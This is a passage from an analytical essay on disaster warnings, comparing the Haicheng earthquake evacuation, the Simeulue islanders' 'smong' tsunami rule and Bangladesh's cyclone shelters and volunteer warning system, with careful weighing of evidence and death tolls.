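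An unusually large share of the foreshocks were strong. Seismologists describe the mix of earthquake sizes with the formula log₁₀ N = a − bM, where N is the number of earthquakes of at least magnitude M, a reflects how active the area is, and b shows how fast the numbers fall as magnitude rises. Adams gives a b of 0.9 for the aftershocks, which is normal, and 0.56 for the foreshocks. The number of earthquakes falls about eightfold with each one-unit increase in magnitude when b is 0.9, but less than fourfold when b is 0.56. Some other foreshock sequences have also had a low b, but Adams does not list it among the grounds for the warning.

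The largest foreshock, of magnitude 4.7, was felt at 7.51 a.m. on 4 February. Nearly three-quarters of the 527 foreshocks came between midnight and noon that day. They then became less frequent, and were still declining when the warning went out at 2 p.m. An official who wanted to believe that the danger had passed could have cited this decline, just as the fall in sulphur dioxide at Pinatubo could have been mistaken for a good sign.

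### What the records showed later

For many years, foreign scientists could not check the official account. Record keeping was chaotic during the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's political campaign of 1966 to 1976, and the government released few details. Wang, Chen, Sun and Wang gained access to records and witnesses, and published *Predicting the 1975 Haicheng Earthquake* in 2006. Science Friday's *The Rise And Fall Of Earthquake Prediction* and Kelly (2023), in *This Day in History*, summarise what they found.

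| | Adams, from official sources | Wang and colleagues, from records and witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term prediction | A general warning at 2 p.m. on 4 February | No official one, though individual scientists made predictions |
| Trigger for the evacuation | Foreshocks | Foreshocks |
| Extent of the evacuation | Enforced in the towns of Yingkou and Haicheng, uncertain in outlying villages | Uncoordinated and uneven |
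| Deaths | "Very few" | 2,041 |

The two accounts agree on the most important point, that foreshocks got people out of their houses. Their disagreement may also be partly about words, since a message telling two counties to prepare because small earthquakes have increased is a warning even if no institution has predicted a time, place and magnitude. Adams doesn't say who issued the 2 p.m. message.

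The accounts differ more over who deserves the credit. In the official version, the authorities gave instructions and people followed them. According to Science Friday, the strong foreshock that morning led some local officials to order evacuations, but people who had received no order also left their homes. Adams heard that the authorities had arranged outdoor film shows to keep people outside on a winter evening. Science Friday describes a film operator in the village of Shipengyu who feared more earthquakes and showed films outdoors to draw people from their homes. There may have been several such shows, but one man's idea could easily have become official policy as the story was retold.

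Adams found the stories he heard remarkably consistent. Many people in different places told him the same story about stubborn old men who did not believe that the party and the state could predict earthquakes, stayed indoors and died. The stories may have matched because they were accurate, or because his hosts had settled on a version before he came. The head of the provincial earthquake service accompanied him throughout his stay in the area. The later account by Wang and colleagues is more credible because it includes things that embarrassed the authorities. They called the prediction "a blend of confusion, empirical analysis, intuitive judgement, and good luck".

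### Ten thousand observers

The readiness of people in Liaoning to leave their homes had developed over years. Fan (2012), in *Collective Monitoring, Collective Defense*, traces it to an earthquake at Xingtai in 1966 that killed more than 8,000 people. Most Chinese scientists thought they could not predict earthquakes, but two eminent ones argued for prediction and the leadership sided with them. Most houses could not withstand a strong earthquake, and rebuilding the cities would have taken too long and cost too much, so prediction seemed the practical choice. The government also had political reasons. Many people traditionally took a great earthquake as a sign that a reign was ending, and the leaders feared that a disaster in Beijing would expose the country to a Soviet attack.

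The programme relied on ordinary people as well as scientists. Adams reports that Liaoning had about 250 full-time earthquake workers and some 10,000 part-time observers, about 1,000 of them in the two hardest-hit counties. The observers watched for changes in the level and clarity of well water, read simple meters for electric currents in the ground, and reported animals behaving oddly. The seismologists used these reports mainly to decide where to put better instruments. Nobody could tell Adams of a controlled experiment on the animals, and some of the reported changes later turned out to come from nearby irrigation.

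In 1976 Adams praised the programme for teaching people to accept disruption. Science Friday quotes Adams calling public participation "an elaborate social bluff" that also shielded the experts from blame. Both judgements could be right, since the readings may have been nearly worthless as seismology, while taking them kept a thousand people in two counties thinking about earthquakes.

That attention also produced false alarms. After a moderate earthquake on 22 December 1974, the provincial earthquake office predicted another of about magnitude 5 by 5 January. It never came, but 600 workers stayed away from an oilfield. Adams heard that another false alarm at about the same time kept people near Yingkou out of their houses for two days in midwinter. Yet many people in the same area went outside again in February.

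Adams thought people put up with the programme's failures because the government had told them the programme was theirs, so they blamed themselves. That is hard to accept, because few people in China could safely complain about the government. The foreshocks are a simpler explanation, since by 4 February people could feel the ground moving.

### Cao Xianqing's preparations

The most determined local official was Cao Xianqing, a former army officer who ran the earthquake office in Yingkou County, next to Haicheng County. He supervised a network of amateur observatories and made sure every commune had an earthquake office. In late January he became convinced that a large earthquake would strike soon. He set up communication, rescue and transport teams, collected thousands of pieces of winter clothing, and had people prepare about 25 tonnes of baked food.

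Cao's reasons for his prediction were poor. Nautilus' *The Last of the Earthquake Predictors* reports that he later admitted relying partly on the foreshocks but mostly on a book of historical records. According to the book, heavy autumn rains would surely be followed by an earthquake that winter, and the autumn of 1974 had been rainy. If an official in every county in China made predictions from old books, one of them would eventually be right by chance.

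Cao's preparations would have been sensible even if he had only thought an earthquake fairly likely. The bureau had been warning of one since June, the winter had been unusually active, and bread and coats cost little compared with the losses they might prevent. Cao also had a clear job and was willing to act on his own judgement. An abstract in *Sample records for wenchuan earthquake china* attributes the Haicheng success mainly to the pronounced foreshocks and to the "extraordinary readiness" of some local officials to order people out. At Armero, the regional committee had better science and a hazard map, but nobody would order an evacuation.

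Officials at Haicheng also had less to ask of people than those at Pinatubo, where evacuating the slopes took trucks, camps and days of notice. People at Haicheng only had to walk out of their houses, so five and a half hours was plenty of lead time. Staying outside was harder. About half a metre of snow lay on the ground near the epicentre, and the earth had frozen to a depth of a metre. Adams's hosts agreed that they had been lucky. If the earthquake had not struck until the early hours of the morning, many people would probably have gone back to bed.

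### Why so few people died

Published death tolls range from zero to more than 2,000. The Geophysical Institute's *Earthquake Prediction*, an article from the University of Alaska, says that no one died. Kelly writes that the Chinese authorities put the toll below 300. IKCEST's *The situation of earthquake in Liaoning Province in 1975* (2018), from a Chinese disaster-data service, attributes 1,328 deaths to the earthquake itself, 372 to cold and 341 to fires. These add up to 2,041, the total that Wang and colleagues give. The two figures most often quoted for Haicheng, 1,328 and 2,041, therefore differ only in whether they include the deaths from cold and fire.

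Those 713 people make up over a third of the dead. Some of them may have died because they were staying outdoors in makeshift shelters. But the earthquake damaged more than 460,000 houses, so most survivors whose homes were unsafe would have needed shelter in the snow even without a warning.

The estimates of lives saved are even weaker. USGS's *Earthquake research China* suggests that 100,000 casualties might have been expected without the evacuation, and *Historic Earthquakes* puts the number above 150,000. Both figures include the injured, so neither estimates deaths prevented. They also don't show how much the evacuation itself reduced casualties, because at least three other things helped keep the number down.

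The region's houses also helped limit casualties, because many had timber frames, which withstood the shaking fairly well. The most dangerous buildings were newer ones of unreinforced brick and concrete, which mostly housed schools, offices and department stores. The earthquake struck at 7.36 p.m., when these buildings were usually empty and few people were asleep. The USGS had counted the time of day as a reason to expect more casualties, presumably because people would be at home, but home was safer than work. Months of small earthquakes had also made people uneasy about being indoors, and some would have gone out that evening without any official's advice.

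The best evidence for the evacuation comes from the villages nearest the epicentre. Adams reports that virtually every house was destroyed in a zone 20 to 30 kilometres across. One village in the zone had rebuilt all of its roughly 130 houses by September, yet its only casualties were two children slightly injured by falling tiles. Timber frames can keep a ruined house from crushing everyone inside, but it is hard to believe that 130 families were indoors and came out unhurt. The village may not have been typical, since Adams's hosts decided what he saw. Going outdoors very probably saved many lives, but a figure of 100,000 includes people who would have survived anyway because of the type of building and the time of day.

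Haicheng therefore easily meets the criterion for timing and, with large uncertainty, the one for a lower toll. It is less clear whether people moved because of a warning, since the foreshocks that prompted officials to issue warnings also frightened residents directly.

### Tangshan, 1976

Eighteen months later, at 3.42 a.m. on 28 July 1976, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake levelled Tangshan, an industrial city east of Beijing. Officials counted about 242,000 dead in a region of 1.5 million people. Science Friday reports that many people believe the true number was two or three times higher. By the official count, about one person in six died, compared with about one in 500 around Haicheng.

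Comparing Haicheng with Tangshan helps explain what made the Haicheng evacuation possible. Tangshan had the same national programme, its own amateur observers and the recent example of Haicheng's celebrated success, but it had no foreshocks and nobody evacuated the city. The comparison is much less useful for estimating how many lives the Haicheng warnings saved, because the Tangshan earthquake released over five times as much energy, on an unknown fault directly beneath the city, while most people were asleep.

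Some Chinese scientists have argued that the authorities missed a warning before the Tangshan earthquake. *The success of the prediction of Haicheng earthquake* (2008) contrasts Haicheng with the "negligence" of Tangshan. Amateurs around Tangshan had found some anomalies beforehand, and the national earthquake authorities had not focused on the region. But observers were reporting anomalies in many places, and officials could not have evacuated a city for each one. To act on the Tangshan anomalies, they would have needed some way to distinguish them from those that no earthquake followed.

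Chinese officials lost confidence in prediction after Tangshan. *2008 Wenchuan earthquake* (2010) describes a policy shift towards limiting damage, which became definite after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake killed about 70,000 people. Stronger buildings don't depend on anyone recognising a signal. The abstract that credits Haicheng's local officials also reports that many buildings in the worst-shaken areas stayed up in 2008, whereas most of the comparable areas of Tangshan had been razed. However, IEF, a Chinese earthquake forecasting institute, still holds that Haicheng showed that some earthquakes can be predicted, and that even an imperfect prediction was useful.

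### The Qinglong story

Supporters of prediction often cite Qinglong, a rural county roughly 100 kilometres northeast of Tangshan. In their account, county officials heard that an earthquake might be coming and, in the last days before it struck, told residents to prepare, and almost nobody there died. If this is right, people acted in time on a warning even though there were no foreshocks, and people in Tangshan could have done the same.

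People with a stake in the story have helped keep it alive. Global Voices' *China seismologist claimed Sichuan earthquake was predicted* (2008) includes a photograph of Geng Qingguo and Wang Chengmin, two advocates of prediction, taken before a 2006 conference called "From Haicheng Earthquake to Qinglong Miracle". The accompanying text criticizes the scientific establishment for excluding such people. Even if they were treated unfairly, they may be wrong about Qinglong.

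The main difficulty is that shaking weakens with distance, so a county 100 kilometres away would have lost far fewer people than Tangshan even if nobody there had prepared. As a rough comparison, the Haicheng evacuation order did not cover Anshan, a city of about a million people some 50 kilometres from the epicentre, and Adams saw no sign of major damage there. The Tangshan earthquake was stronger and would have done more harm at the same distance, but a low toll in Qinglong is still weak evidence that the preparations saved many lives. A convincing case would show that neighbouring counties, with similar houses and similar shaking but no warning, lost many more people.

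Qinglong's officials may still have acted wisely, since sleeping outside for a few nights is much less of a hardship in July than in February. But if a county took an easy precaution and happened to need it, that would not show that anyone could predict the earthquake.

### Were the other anomalies a signal?

Foreshocks may not have been the only useful signal. In *Revisiting the predictability of the Haicheng and Tangshan earthquakes*, Sornette and colleagues (2020) re-examined levelling surveys and measurements of magnetism, electric currents, gravity, ground stress, and the level and radon content of well water. Because any single reading of this kind is noisy, they counted anomalies of all kinds together, excluding foreshocks, and tracked the count over time. They report strong evidence that the number of anomalies accelerated before both earthquakes.

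If they are right, Tangshan did have escalating signals, and the observers failed to add them up. The method is reasonable because many weak signs can be informative together even when each is unreliable.

A simpler explanation for the increase is that people were looking much harder for anomalies during the last eight months before the earthquake. After the June 1974 forecast, Liaoning added seismograph stations and put more emphasis on its amateur observers. They would probably have found more anomalies even if nothing underground had changed. A rising count is evidence of a change underground only if the search effort stays constant or the count is corrected for changes in effort.

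The most serious objection is that people compiled the anomalies after the earthquakes, when they already knew the dates. Sornette and colleagues used data that observers had reportedly had available in real time, which is better than relying on memories. But someone still had to decide later which changes in a well or a meter reading counted as anomalies, and a change shortly before a disaster looks more important than the same change in a quiet year. Fan quotes a 1977 Chinese book's account of more than a hundred weasels moving into a village three days before the Tangshan earthquake, but nobody had been compiling reports of weasels in villages where no earthquake followed. Records from before two earthquakes also cannot show how often similar clusters of anomalies occurred without an earthquake, and without that number an official cannot tell whether a cluster justifies an evacuation.

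Scientists can avoid this problem by choosing a place and installing the instruments before the earthquake. American seismologists did so at Parkfield, a small town on California's San Andreas fault where earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had come every 22 years on average since 1857. They expected the next one between 1983 and 1993, and from 1985 they covered the area with instruments to record any precursor. The earthquake did not come until 2004. It was probably the fairest test anyone had made, and the seismologist Lucy Jones told Science Friday that there had been "absolutely no precursors". Parkfield was a much smaller earthquake than Haicheng, so the result does not rule out precursors to larger ones.

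## Precedent as a rule everyone knows: Simeulue and the 2004 tsunami

People on Simeulue, an Indonesian island off the west coast of Sumatra, had an easier task than the officials in Liaoning who were trying to predict an earthquake, because the tsunami they feared would follow an earthquake, which anyone can feel. On the morning of 26 December 2004, one of the largest earthquakes ever measured began about 40 kilometres from the island's northern tip. The tsunami that followed killed roughly 170,000 people in Aceh, Simeulue's province. Simeulue had about 78,000 people, nearly all of them on a narrow strip of flat land along the coast, and local officials counted seven deaths. The islanders had received no official warning, but they ran to the hills because they had grown up with a rule about what to do.

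### From a disaster to a rule

The islanders' word for a tsunami, *smong*, refers to a sequence of three events: a strong earthquake, a retreat of the sea, and a giant wave. Baumwoll (2008), in *The Value of Indigenous Knowledge for Disaster Risk Reduction*, found that even children could list them. The word also stands for an instruction to run to the mountain without waiting if there is a big earthquake and the sea recedes. Sutton, Paton and colleagues (2020), in *Sustaining a Transformative Disaster Risk Reduction Strategy*, interviewed 58 survivors and heard much the same version of this instruction all over the island.

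The rule dates from 4 January 1907, when a tsunami devastated Simeulue. Nobody knows how many people died, but island tradition puts the toll as high as 70% of the population. *Smong* (McAdoo, Dengler and colleagues, 2006) reports accounts of survivors finding bodies in the tops of coconut trees more than 10 metres high. The word "smong" already existed in 1907, but it doesn't seem to have come with any advice.

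Afterwards families told the story to their children, usually at bedtime, and added the names of relatives who had died. Sixty percent of the people Sutton and colleagues interviewed said they had heard it from their grandmothers. One man's grandmother told it every Thursday evening when the family gathered to read the Koran, and as a boy he was bored because it was always the same. People also used the word smong in daily life. They called a father's rage a smong, and worked out someone's age by asking how old the person had been when the smong came.

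Islanders also retold the story of the 1907 tsunami after smaller earthquakes. After a strong one in 2002, many people got ready to leave and watched the sea, but stayed at home because the water didn't recede. A local official from the mainland first heard about 1907 in the conversations that followed.

Popular accounts also credit songs and lullabies, but the evidence for these is weaker, and people probably learned about smong mainly from family stories. People interviewed by Sutton and colleagues in 2016 and 2017 remembered the songs and lullabies, but by then smong had been famous for over a decade. Baumwoll cites an earlier study that looked for a lullaby about the 1907 tsunami and found none, though parents may have made up their own. Nobody she interviewed in 2008 knew a traditional song about it either. *Indigenous knowledge management to enhance community resilience to tsunami risk*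 (Rahman, Sakurai and Munadi, 2017) reports that some writers added advice about disasters to traditional songs after 2004.

### The minutes after the earthquake

The shaking threw people to the ground, and many thought the world was ending. When it stopped, they felt sick and dizzy. In some villages young men went to check the sea while others started uphill. One islander was shocked to see no water all the way out to a nearby island. The young men came back shouting "Smong!" and "Lari!", which means "run".

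Langi, a village of about 800 people on the north coast, had the least time to evacuate. The wave arrived about eight minutes after the shaking stopped. It was 10 to 15 metres high and left only the concrete foundations of the houses. The villagers had reached ground 30 metres above the sea before it arrived, and none of them died.

Individual accounts show that people who knew the rule did not always go straight to high ground. Amir Hamzah, a villager whose story Baumwoll retells, first ran towards the sea to get clear of his house. When he saw that the water had gone, he remembered what his parents had told him, but he went home for his sarong and did not head for the mountains until the water was at his ankles. The head of a hamlet in Langi was two hours away by boat when the earthquake struck. He knew the rule, but the sea had not receded where he was, so he set off for home to find his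 family. On the way, the tsunami threw his boat onto a hill.

He survived by luck, and his story points to a weakness in the rule. In the version McAdoo and colleagues give, a minute of strong shaking is reason enough to run. Other versions also require the sea to retreat, which saves people from running after every earthquake but leaves less time to escape. Prasetya, Diposaptono and Hidayat (2005), in *Coastal damage and casualties on Semeulue Island*, put the interval between the retreat and the first wave at only 5 to 10 minutes.

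### Counting the dead

McAdoo and colleagues report seven deaths caused directly by the tsunami, a figure they got from local officials. Sutton (2017), writing in the magazine *Fire Australia*, gives five. His *Too good to be true*, published the same year, gives seven but reports that islanders blame the earthquake for six of them and the tsunami for only one, the death of a man named Laksahmin.

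UN data listed 35 deaths from the earthquake and tsunami together. Of these, 22 were in the district around Sinabang, the capital. The tsunami did not flood Sinabang, so McAdoo and colleagues assume that the earthquake caused most of these deaths. This is plausible, although they also found that the earthquake did little serious damage to buildings there.

The highest figure for deaths on Simeulue is 44, in *Ethnic groups' response to the 26 December 2004 earthquake and tsunami*. *Reconstructing Society Through Memory* (2026) suggests that it may include people who died in a second great earthquake in March 2005. That can't fully explain the figure, because the March earthquake killed more than 100 people on the island. Even 44 deaths would be less than 0.06% of the island's population. Aceh as a whole lost about 5%, according to *Learning From Natural Experiments to Accelerate Demographic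 Research on Climate-Related Threats*.

### Why nobody had to give an order

Most warnings pass through several people, and the one at Armero never reached those who needed it. On Simeulue, the earthquake itself was the warning, and the islanders' grandparents had taught them decades earlier what it meant. People who felt it decided for themselves to run. They didn't wait for a mayor to order an evacuation, so no mayor could delay it.

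An official warning would have come too late for Langi. McAdoo and colleagues estimate that even with ocean sensors, scientists would have needed at least 10 minutes to analyse the data, and then someone would have had to warn the villages.

A family that ran from a false alarm would also lose only a few hours, whereas an unnecessary evacuation of a city can be very expensive for a government. Preparation required little too. Residents on the southeast coast said they had put up bamboo frames on a ridge in advance, so a family only had to throw a tarpaulin over one to have a shelter. Elsewhere, Sutton found evacuation paths overgrown with vines.

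The rule was more effective because people who heard the shout knew what it meant. PreventionWeb describes a student from Simeulue who was on a bridge in Banda Aceh, the provincial capital, when the sea receded. He shouted "Smong!" and "Run!", but the people near him did not know the word "smong" and looked at him as if he were mad.

A rule like this helps only when people can sense the danger. In Sri Lanka and East Africa nobody felt the earthquake, and the tsunami took hours to arrive, so an official warning could have saved many lives there. The rule could also fail close to the source. The Earth Observatory of Singapore's *The Legend that Saves Lives* explains that two earthquakes struck in 1907. The first caused the tsunami and a later one destroyed many houses, but people came to remember them as a single event. The strong shaking in the story may therefore come partly from the later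 earthquake. Some earthquakes cause large tsunamis after only mild shaking, and people following the rule might not run from one of those unless they saw the sea retreat.

### Was it the story or the hills?

Simeulue had advantages besides its story. Steep ridges rise close behind most of the coast. Advice to move to higher ground was useless in Kolwa East in Kenya, where the whole ward is flat, and Bangladesh had to build shelters because its coast has no hills. The waves were also smaller in the south of the island, averaging about 3 metres, so many people there might have survived without any rule.

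The earthquake raised the north of the island by about 1.2 metres, according to Prasetya and colleagues, while the south end sank. Some islanders credit the uplift for their survival, but it would have made little difference to a wave of 10 to 15 metres.

The best comparison is between Langi and Jantang, a community on the Aceh mainland that McAdoo and colleagues also surveyed.

| | Langi, Simeulue | Jantang, mainland |
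|---|---|---|
| Distance from the epicentre | About 40 km | 225 km |
| Time from the end of the shaking to the first wave | 8 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Height of the water | 10 to 15 m at the shore | Left a refrigerator 19 m above sea level |
| Population | About 800 | About 10,000 |
| Deaths | None | By some reports, well over half |

Jantang had more than twice as much time and had hills nearby. None of the four survivors McAdoo and colleagues interviewed had connected the shaking with danger from the sea. But the two places differed in other ways. The water may have reached higher in Jantang, and the area was at war. Many people mistook the noise of the approaching wave for gunfire between the army and separatist guerrillas, and stayed indoors as they usually did during a battle. Even people who recognised the signs might have been afraid to run into hills where guerrillas were known to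 hide.

A year after the tsunami, the Asian Disaster Reduction Center (ADRC) surveyed 1,000 survivors in and around Banda Aceh and about 500 people on Simeulue. In the Banda Aceh area, 88.5% said they had never heard of a tsunami before the disaster, and only 3.2% had heard of one from family or friends. On Simeulue, 46% had heard of tsunamis from family or friends and about 13% had never heard of them, though some of that 13% may have known tsunamis only by the word smong.

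The wave caught 11% of the islanders surveyed and 42% of the mainlanders. Part of this difference comes from exposure, since water destroyed, damaged or flooded the homes of 45% of the islanders and 97% of the mainlanders. After a rough adjustment for that, the wave still caught fewer islanders, about 25 for every 100 whose homes it hit, compared with about 44 on the mainland. The mainland survey also could not include the many thousands who had drowned.

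One exception on Simeulue itself also supports the explanation. *Reconstructing Society Through Memory* describes a man who had moved there from Nias, another island off Sumatra, and had heard about smong only from his neighbours. When they fled to the hills in 2004, he walked to the shore to see whether the story was true. He saw the wave too late to reach high ground and survived by climbing a coconut tree.

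McAdoo and colleagues' claim that the rule saved thousands of lives is reasonable, but nobody can give a precise number. If Simeulue had lost 5% of its people, as Aceh did, about 3,900 would have died. This may be too low, because Aceh's population includes people who lived far inland, while nearly everyone on Simeulue lived by the sea. But tsunami deaths varied widely. In one large study of the affected districts, 60% of communities had none, and the worst-hit lost nearly two-thirds of their people. Some islanders would also have run once they saw the wave, even without the rule.

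### Why the mainland had no such rule

The 1907 tsunami struck about 950 kilometres of the Sumatran coast, including mainland towns that the 2004 tsunami hit again. Those towns had words and stories about tsunamis but no rule like Simeulue's, so a past disaster is not enough by itself to protect people. Rahman and colleagues report that people in Banda Aceh had a tradition called *ie beuna* and people in Singkil, further south, had one called *gloro*, but that listeners enjoyed them as poetry. Some people told ADRC that *ie beuna* was a story about a great wave at the end of the world, which would not have taught listeners to run uphill.

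*Disaster risk, disaster resilience and traditional cultures as collective memory* describes a similar tradition in Central Sulawesi, another part of Indonesia. People there passed down stories of earthquakes and a retreating sea, but often as myths, including one about a dog fighting a giant eel. *What's in a name* argues that having a specific word helped Simeulue keep its memory alive. The word may have helped, but it can't have been enough, since the mainland also had such words, and so did Simeulue before 1907. The islanders' story also included instructions on what to do.

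It is less clear why only Simeulue developed such a story. The head of Aceh's council for customary law suggested to Rahman and colleagues that three decades of armed conflict had disrupted culture on the mainland. But the conflict began about 70 years after the 1907 tsunami, so at most it explains why a mainland rule later died out, and there is little sign that one ever existed. A more likely reason is that the tsunami killed such a large share of the islanders that almost every surviving family had dead relatives to talk about. This is a guess, because nobody reliably counted the dead in 1907.

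### Whether the memory will last

Family stories passed on by word of mouth typically last three or four generations, about 80 to 100 years. The two tsunamis on Simeulue were 97 years apart, so in 2004 many adults had heard the story from people who had lived through the first one. At Armero, the gap between disasters was 140 years. If the second tsunami had come in 2050, far fewer people on Simeulue might have run.

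The 2004 disaster gave the island a new generation of witnesses and changed how young people learn about smong. Researchers interviewed 35 people in 2024 for *Reconstructing Society Through Memory*. Those born after 2004 still heard the story from their families but did not necessarily believe it until they saw videos of the tsunami. They also used social media to find out how strong an earthquake had been. Checking could help them ignore harmless earthquakes, but in a village like Langi it could use up the time they need to escape.

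Teachers and officials have begun to do some of the teaching about smong that grandmothers did. Rahman and colleagues found no formal teaching about it in 2017, but by 2024 some schools had included it in lessons and the local disaster agency was aiming its talks at people born after the tsunami. The island also has a smong monument, and one resident has made comics about it. Lessons can work even without a century of family stories. Schools in Japan had taught children since 2005 to flee on their own after an earthquake, and in 2011 about 2,900 pupils ran to high ground without waiting for instructions and survived.

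Official warnings may weaken the habit of evacuating without being told to. *Knowledge, attitude, and practices of tsunami-prone communities, Nias, Indonesia* reports a survey in which 77% of people said they would go to high ground at once after a strong earthquake lasting more than 20 seconds. Yet 30% said they would wait for a government order to evacuate. Some people must have given both answers, since the figures total more than 100%.

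Nobody knows what share of young people on Simeulue would run today. The 2024 interviews don't measure this, because the researchers chose only people who already knew something about smong. The islanders' last big test came in March 2005, when another great earthquake struck in the middle of the night and they ran for the hills again. The tsunami that followed killed no one on Simeulue, but the 2004 tsunami had struck only three months earlier, and many people were still living in camps inland.

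## Precedent as shelters and volunteers: cyclones in Bangladesh and Odisha

Simeulue's rule would be of little use on the coast of Bangladesh, which has no hills to run to. The deadliest part of a cyclone there is the storm surge, the seawater that the wind piles up against the land. The coast bends almost at a right angle in the northeastern corner of the Bay of Bengal, and *Observations of cyclone-induced storm surge in coastal Bangladesh* (Chiu and Small, 2015) cites an early model in which such a bend nearly doubles the surge. People on the low islands and mudflats need a strong building that stands above the water, and it has to be built years before the storm.

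Cyclones had killed many people on the Bangladesh coast long before it had many shelters. Alam (2023), in *Factors of cyclone disaster deaths in coastal Bangladesh*, lists storms that killed about 300,000 people in 1876 and 175,000 in 1897. *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing* reports that after cyclones killed around 20,000 more in 1960 and 1961, the government built 132 two-storey council offices with upper floors for use as shelters. Alam counts only 44 cyclone shelters in 1970, perhaps because he uses a stricter definition, but either number was small for a coast with millions of people.

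### The volunteers

The Bhola cyclone struck on 12 November 1970, when Bangladesh was still East Pakistan. It killed between 300,000 and 500,000 people, more than any other tropical cyclone on record, though UNDRR gives the official toll as one million. In 1972 the Red Cross set up the Cyclone Preparedness Programme (CPP) at the request of the UN General Assembly. Bangladesh Red Crescent Society's *Cyclone Preparedness Programme (CPP)* reports that the programme started with 20,310 volunteers and that the government took responsibility for it in July 1973. It now has about 76,000 volunteers, half of them women.

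The Meteorological Department forecasts the storm and sends bulletins to the programme's headquarters in Dhaka, which radios them to offices along the coast. Those offices alert a committee in each union, the lowest tier of local government, and the committees alert village teams. Volunteers then go round with megaphones, hand sirens and loudspeakers on bicycles, tell people to go to a shelter, and help them get there. After the storm they rescue people and give first aid.

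This chain is nearly as long as the one that failed at Armero, but everyone in it knows their job beforehand. *Capitalising on the Cyclone Preparedness Programme (CPP) to build community resilience* (Irfanullah and Miah, 2015) explains that standing orders and a 2012 law define the roles of volunteers and officials from the village to the capital. The volunteers who deliver the final warning are neighbours of the people they warn. *Hazard Warnings and Compliance with Evacuation Orders* (Paul, 2008) reports that villagers choose the volunteers, who are usually teachers, social workers or community leaders. Between storms the volunteers hold drills and meetings, which a Bangladeshi official described to UNDRR as a way "to fight complacency".

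The weakest part of the system was the message, which was largely a number. The government had designed its storm signals for ports and ships. Signals 8, 9 and 10 all meant the same degree of danger and differed only in the storm's expected path relative to the port of Chittagong, but villagers assumed that 10 was worse than 8. Nor could families tell from a signal number how high the water would rise or when to leave.

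### 1991: the warning that most people heard

On the night of 29 April 1991, a cyclone with winds and a surge similar to Bhola's struck the coast around Chittagong. Bhola had struck only 20 years earlier and more than 20,000 volunteers were at work, yet the death toll is usually given as about 138,000. *Competing Constructions of Calamity* (Dove and Khan, 2021) describes an international argument afterwards about whether to blame nature or the country's social, economic and political conditions.

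*Atmospheric hazards preparedness in Bangladesh* reports that researchers who went to the coast within two weeks of the cyclone judged the detection and monitoring of the storm and the spread of the warning "very successful". About three months after the storm, interviewers surveyed 2,000 households in 12 of the worst-hit unions. Chowdhury, Choudhury and colleagues report in *Cyclone Aftermath* that nearly three-quarters of the people interviewed had heard the warning, but at least three-quarters had not believed that a major cyclone would hit their area. The air force and navy seem to have been just as doubtful, because they left aircraft and ships unsecured and lost them.

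Residents had reasons for their doubts. Between 1980 and 1991 the bay produced 59 depressions, and about once every two years one of them led to a "great danger" signal. The last big cyclone on the island of Kutubdia had come in 1960 and was much weaker than this one. This cyclone also came in April, during the dry season, when people expected the parched ponds and fields to soak up any water that came ashore. Past storms had led people to fear cyclones in autumn, since fewer than a quarter of those recorded had come in the first half of the year and Bhola had struck in November.

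Precedent misled the authorities too. Earlier cyclones had done the most harm on the offshore islands, so the government and the Red Crescent concentrated their volunteers and shelters there. On the mainland coast the programme was less organised, and bad roads kept out the rickshaws that carried volunteers from village to village. Very few people heard the warning in Khankhanabad, a mainland union that had the highest death rate in the survey.

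Most of the people at risk had nowhere to go, so disbelief alone cannot explain the toll. The researchers found 25 official shelters in 11 unions, of which only nine were multi-storey cyclone shelters. Ten were single-storey community centres, two of them without roof access, and six were earth mounds with no building on top. There was one shelter for every 7,700 people, and each could hold 2,000 at most, so only about a quarter of the population would have fitted even if every shelter had been usable. *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh*, by Haque, Hashizume and colleagues, cites a finding that flooding left only two in five usable.

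All but two of the 25 official shelters filled anyway. Another 75,000 people in the same unions crowded into houses, schools and offices and onto the roofs of concrete latrines. Most people waited until the water was in their yard, and by then it had covered the paths. If everyone had believed the warning and set out at noon, more of them would have reached a solid building, but the official shelters would not have had room for most of them. The shortage may also have made people less likely to believe the warning, since it is easy to dismiss a warning to go to a full shelter.

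### Who died, and what shelters were worth

The official toll of 131,539 may be too high. The government counted 19,133 dead on the island of Kutubdia, while Chowdhury and colleagues estimated 9,778. They reduced the national toll in the same proportion and got 67,226. This assumes that officials overcounted by the same proportion everywhere, which nobody checked. Even the lower figure makes the 1991 cyclone one of the worst disasters of the century.

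About one person in ten in the surveyed unions died. Children under 15 made up nearly three-quarters of the dead. The death rate was 124 per 1,000 for women and girls and 87 per 1,000 for men and boys. Women were 704 of the 1,206 dead in the household survey, or 58%, though *Lived-Experience of Women’s Well-Being in the Cyclone Shelters of Coastal Bangladesh* repeats a claim that they were 93% of those killed. The gap between the sexes was still large, and it was widest among small children and older people.

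Several things made it harder for women to reach safety. Many had to look after children and elderly relatives, and purdah, the custom of keeping women apart from men outside the family, made it hard for them to enter a crowded shelter. Men usually decided whether the household would leave. Once the water came, long clothes and long hair made swimming harder. Boys sometimes had an advantage over girls. One father told researchers that he could not keep hold of both his son and his daughter in the flood, and let go of his daughter.

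Reaching a solid building greatly improved people's chances of survival. Bern (1993), in *Risk factors for mortality in the Bangladesh cyclone of 1991*, reports on a rapid survey of 1,123 people in 45 clusters of houses. Nearly 22% of those who did not reach a brick or concrete building died, while everyone who reached one survived. Outside this survey, Chowdhury and colleagues recorded eight deaths from crowding and suffocation in shelters that night. Bern's sample was not random, and people who reached solid buildings may have been fitter, richer or further from the sea, but these problems are too small to account for a difference between 22% and zero.

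A smaller cyclone in May 1985 also suggests that shelters save lives. *Cyclone Deaths in Bangladesh, May 1985* (2012) compares two islands that the cyclone hit badly. On Urir Char, which had no shelters, the families studied lost 40% of their members, while those on Sandwip, which had at least eight shelters, lost 3.4%. The islands probably differed in other ways, such as how deep the water was, so we can't attribute the whole difference to shelters.

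Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that a fifth more people would have died in 1991 without the official shelters. If that held along the whole affected coast, the shelters saved between 13,000 and 26,000 lives, depending on which death toll is right.

They also put the cost of preventing a death at about $80. This assumes that a shelter for 2,000 people costs 2.5 million taka and stands in a place where 413 of every 1,000 unsheltered people died. It would prevent 826 deaths, at about 3,000 taka each. The figure is so low because it assumes a full shelter on one of the worst-hit stretches of coast during a catastrophic storm. Most shelters will never be used in those conditions, and all of them need upkeep. But even at 50 times the cost, a shelter would have been a cheap way to save lives.

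### Sidr, 2007

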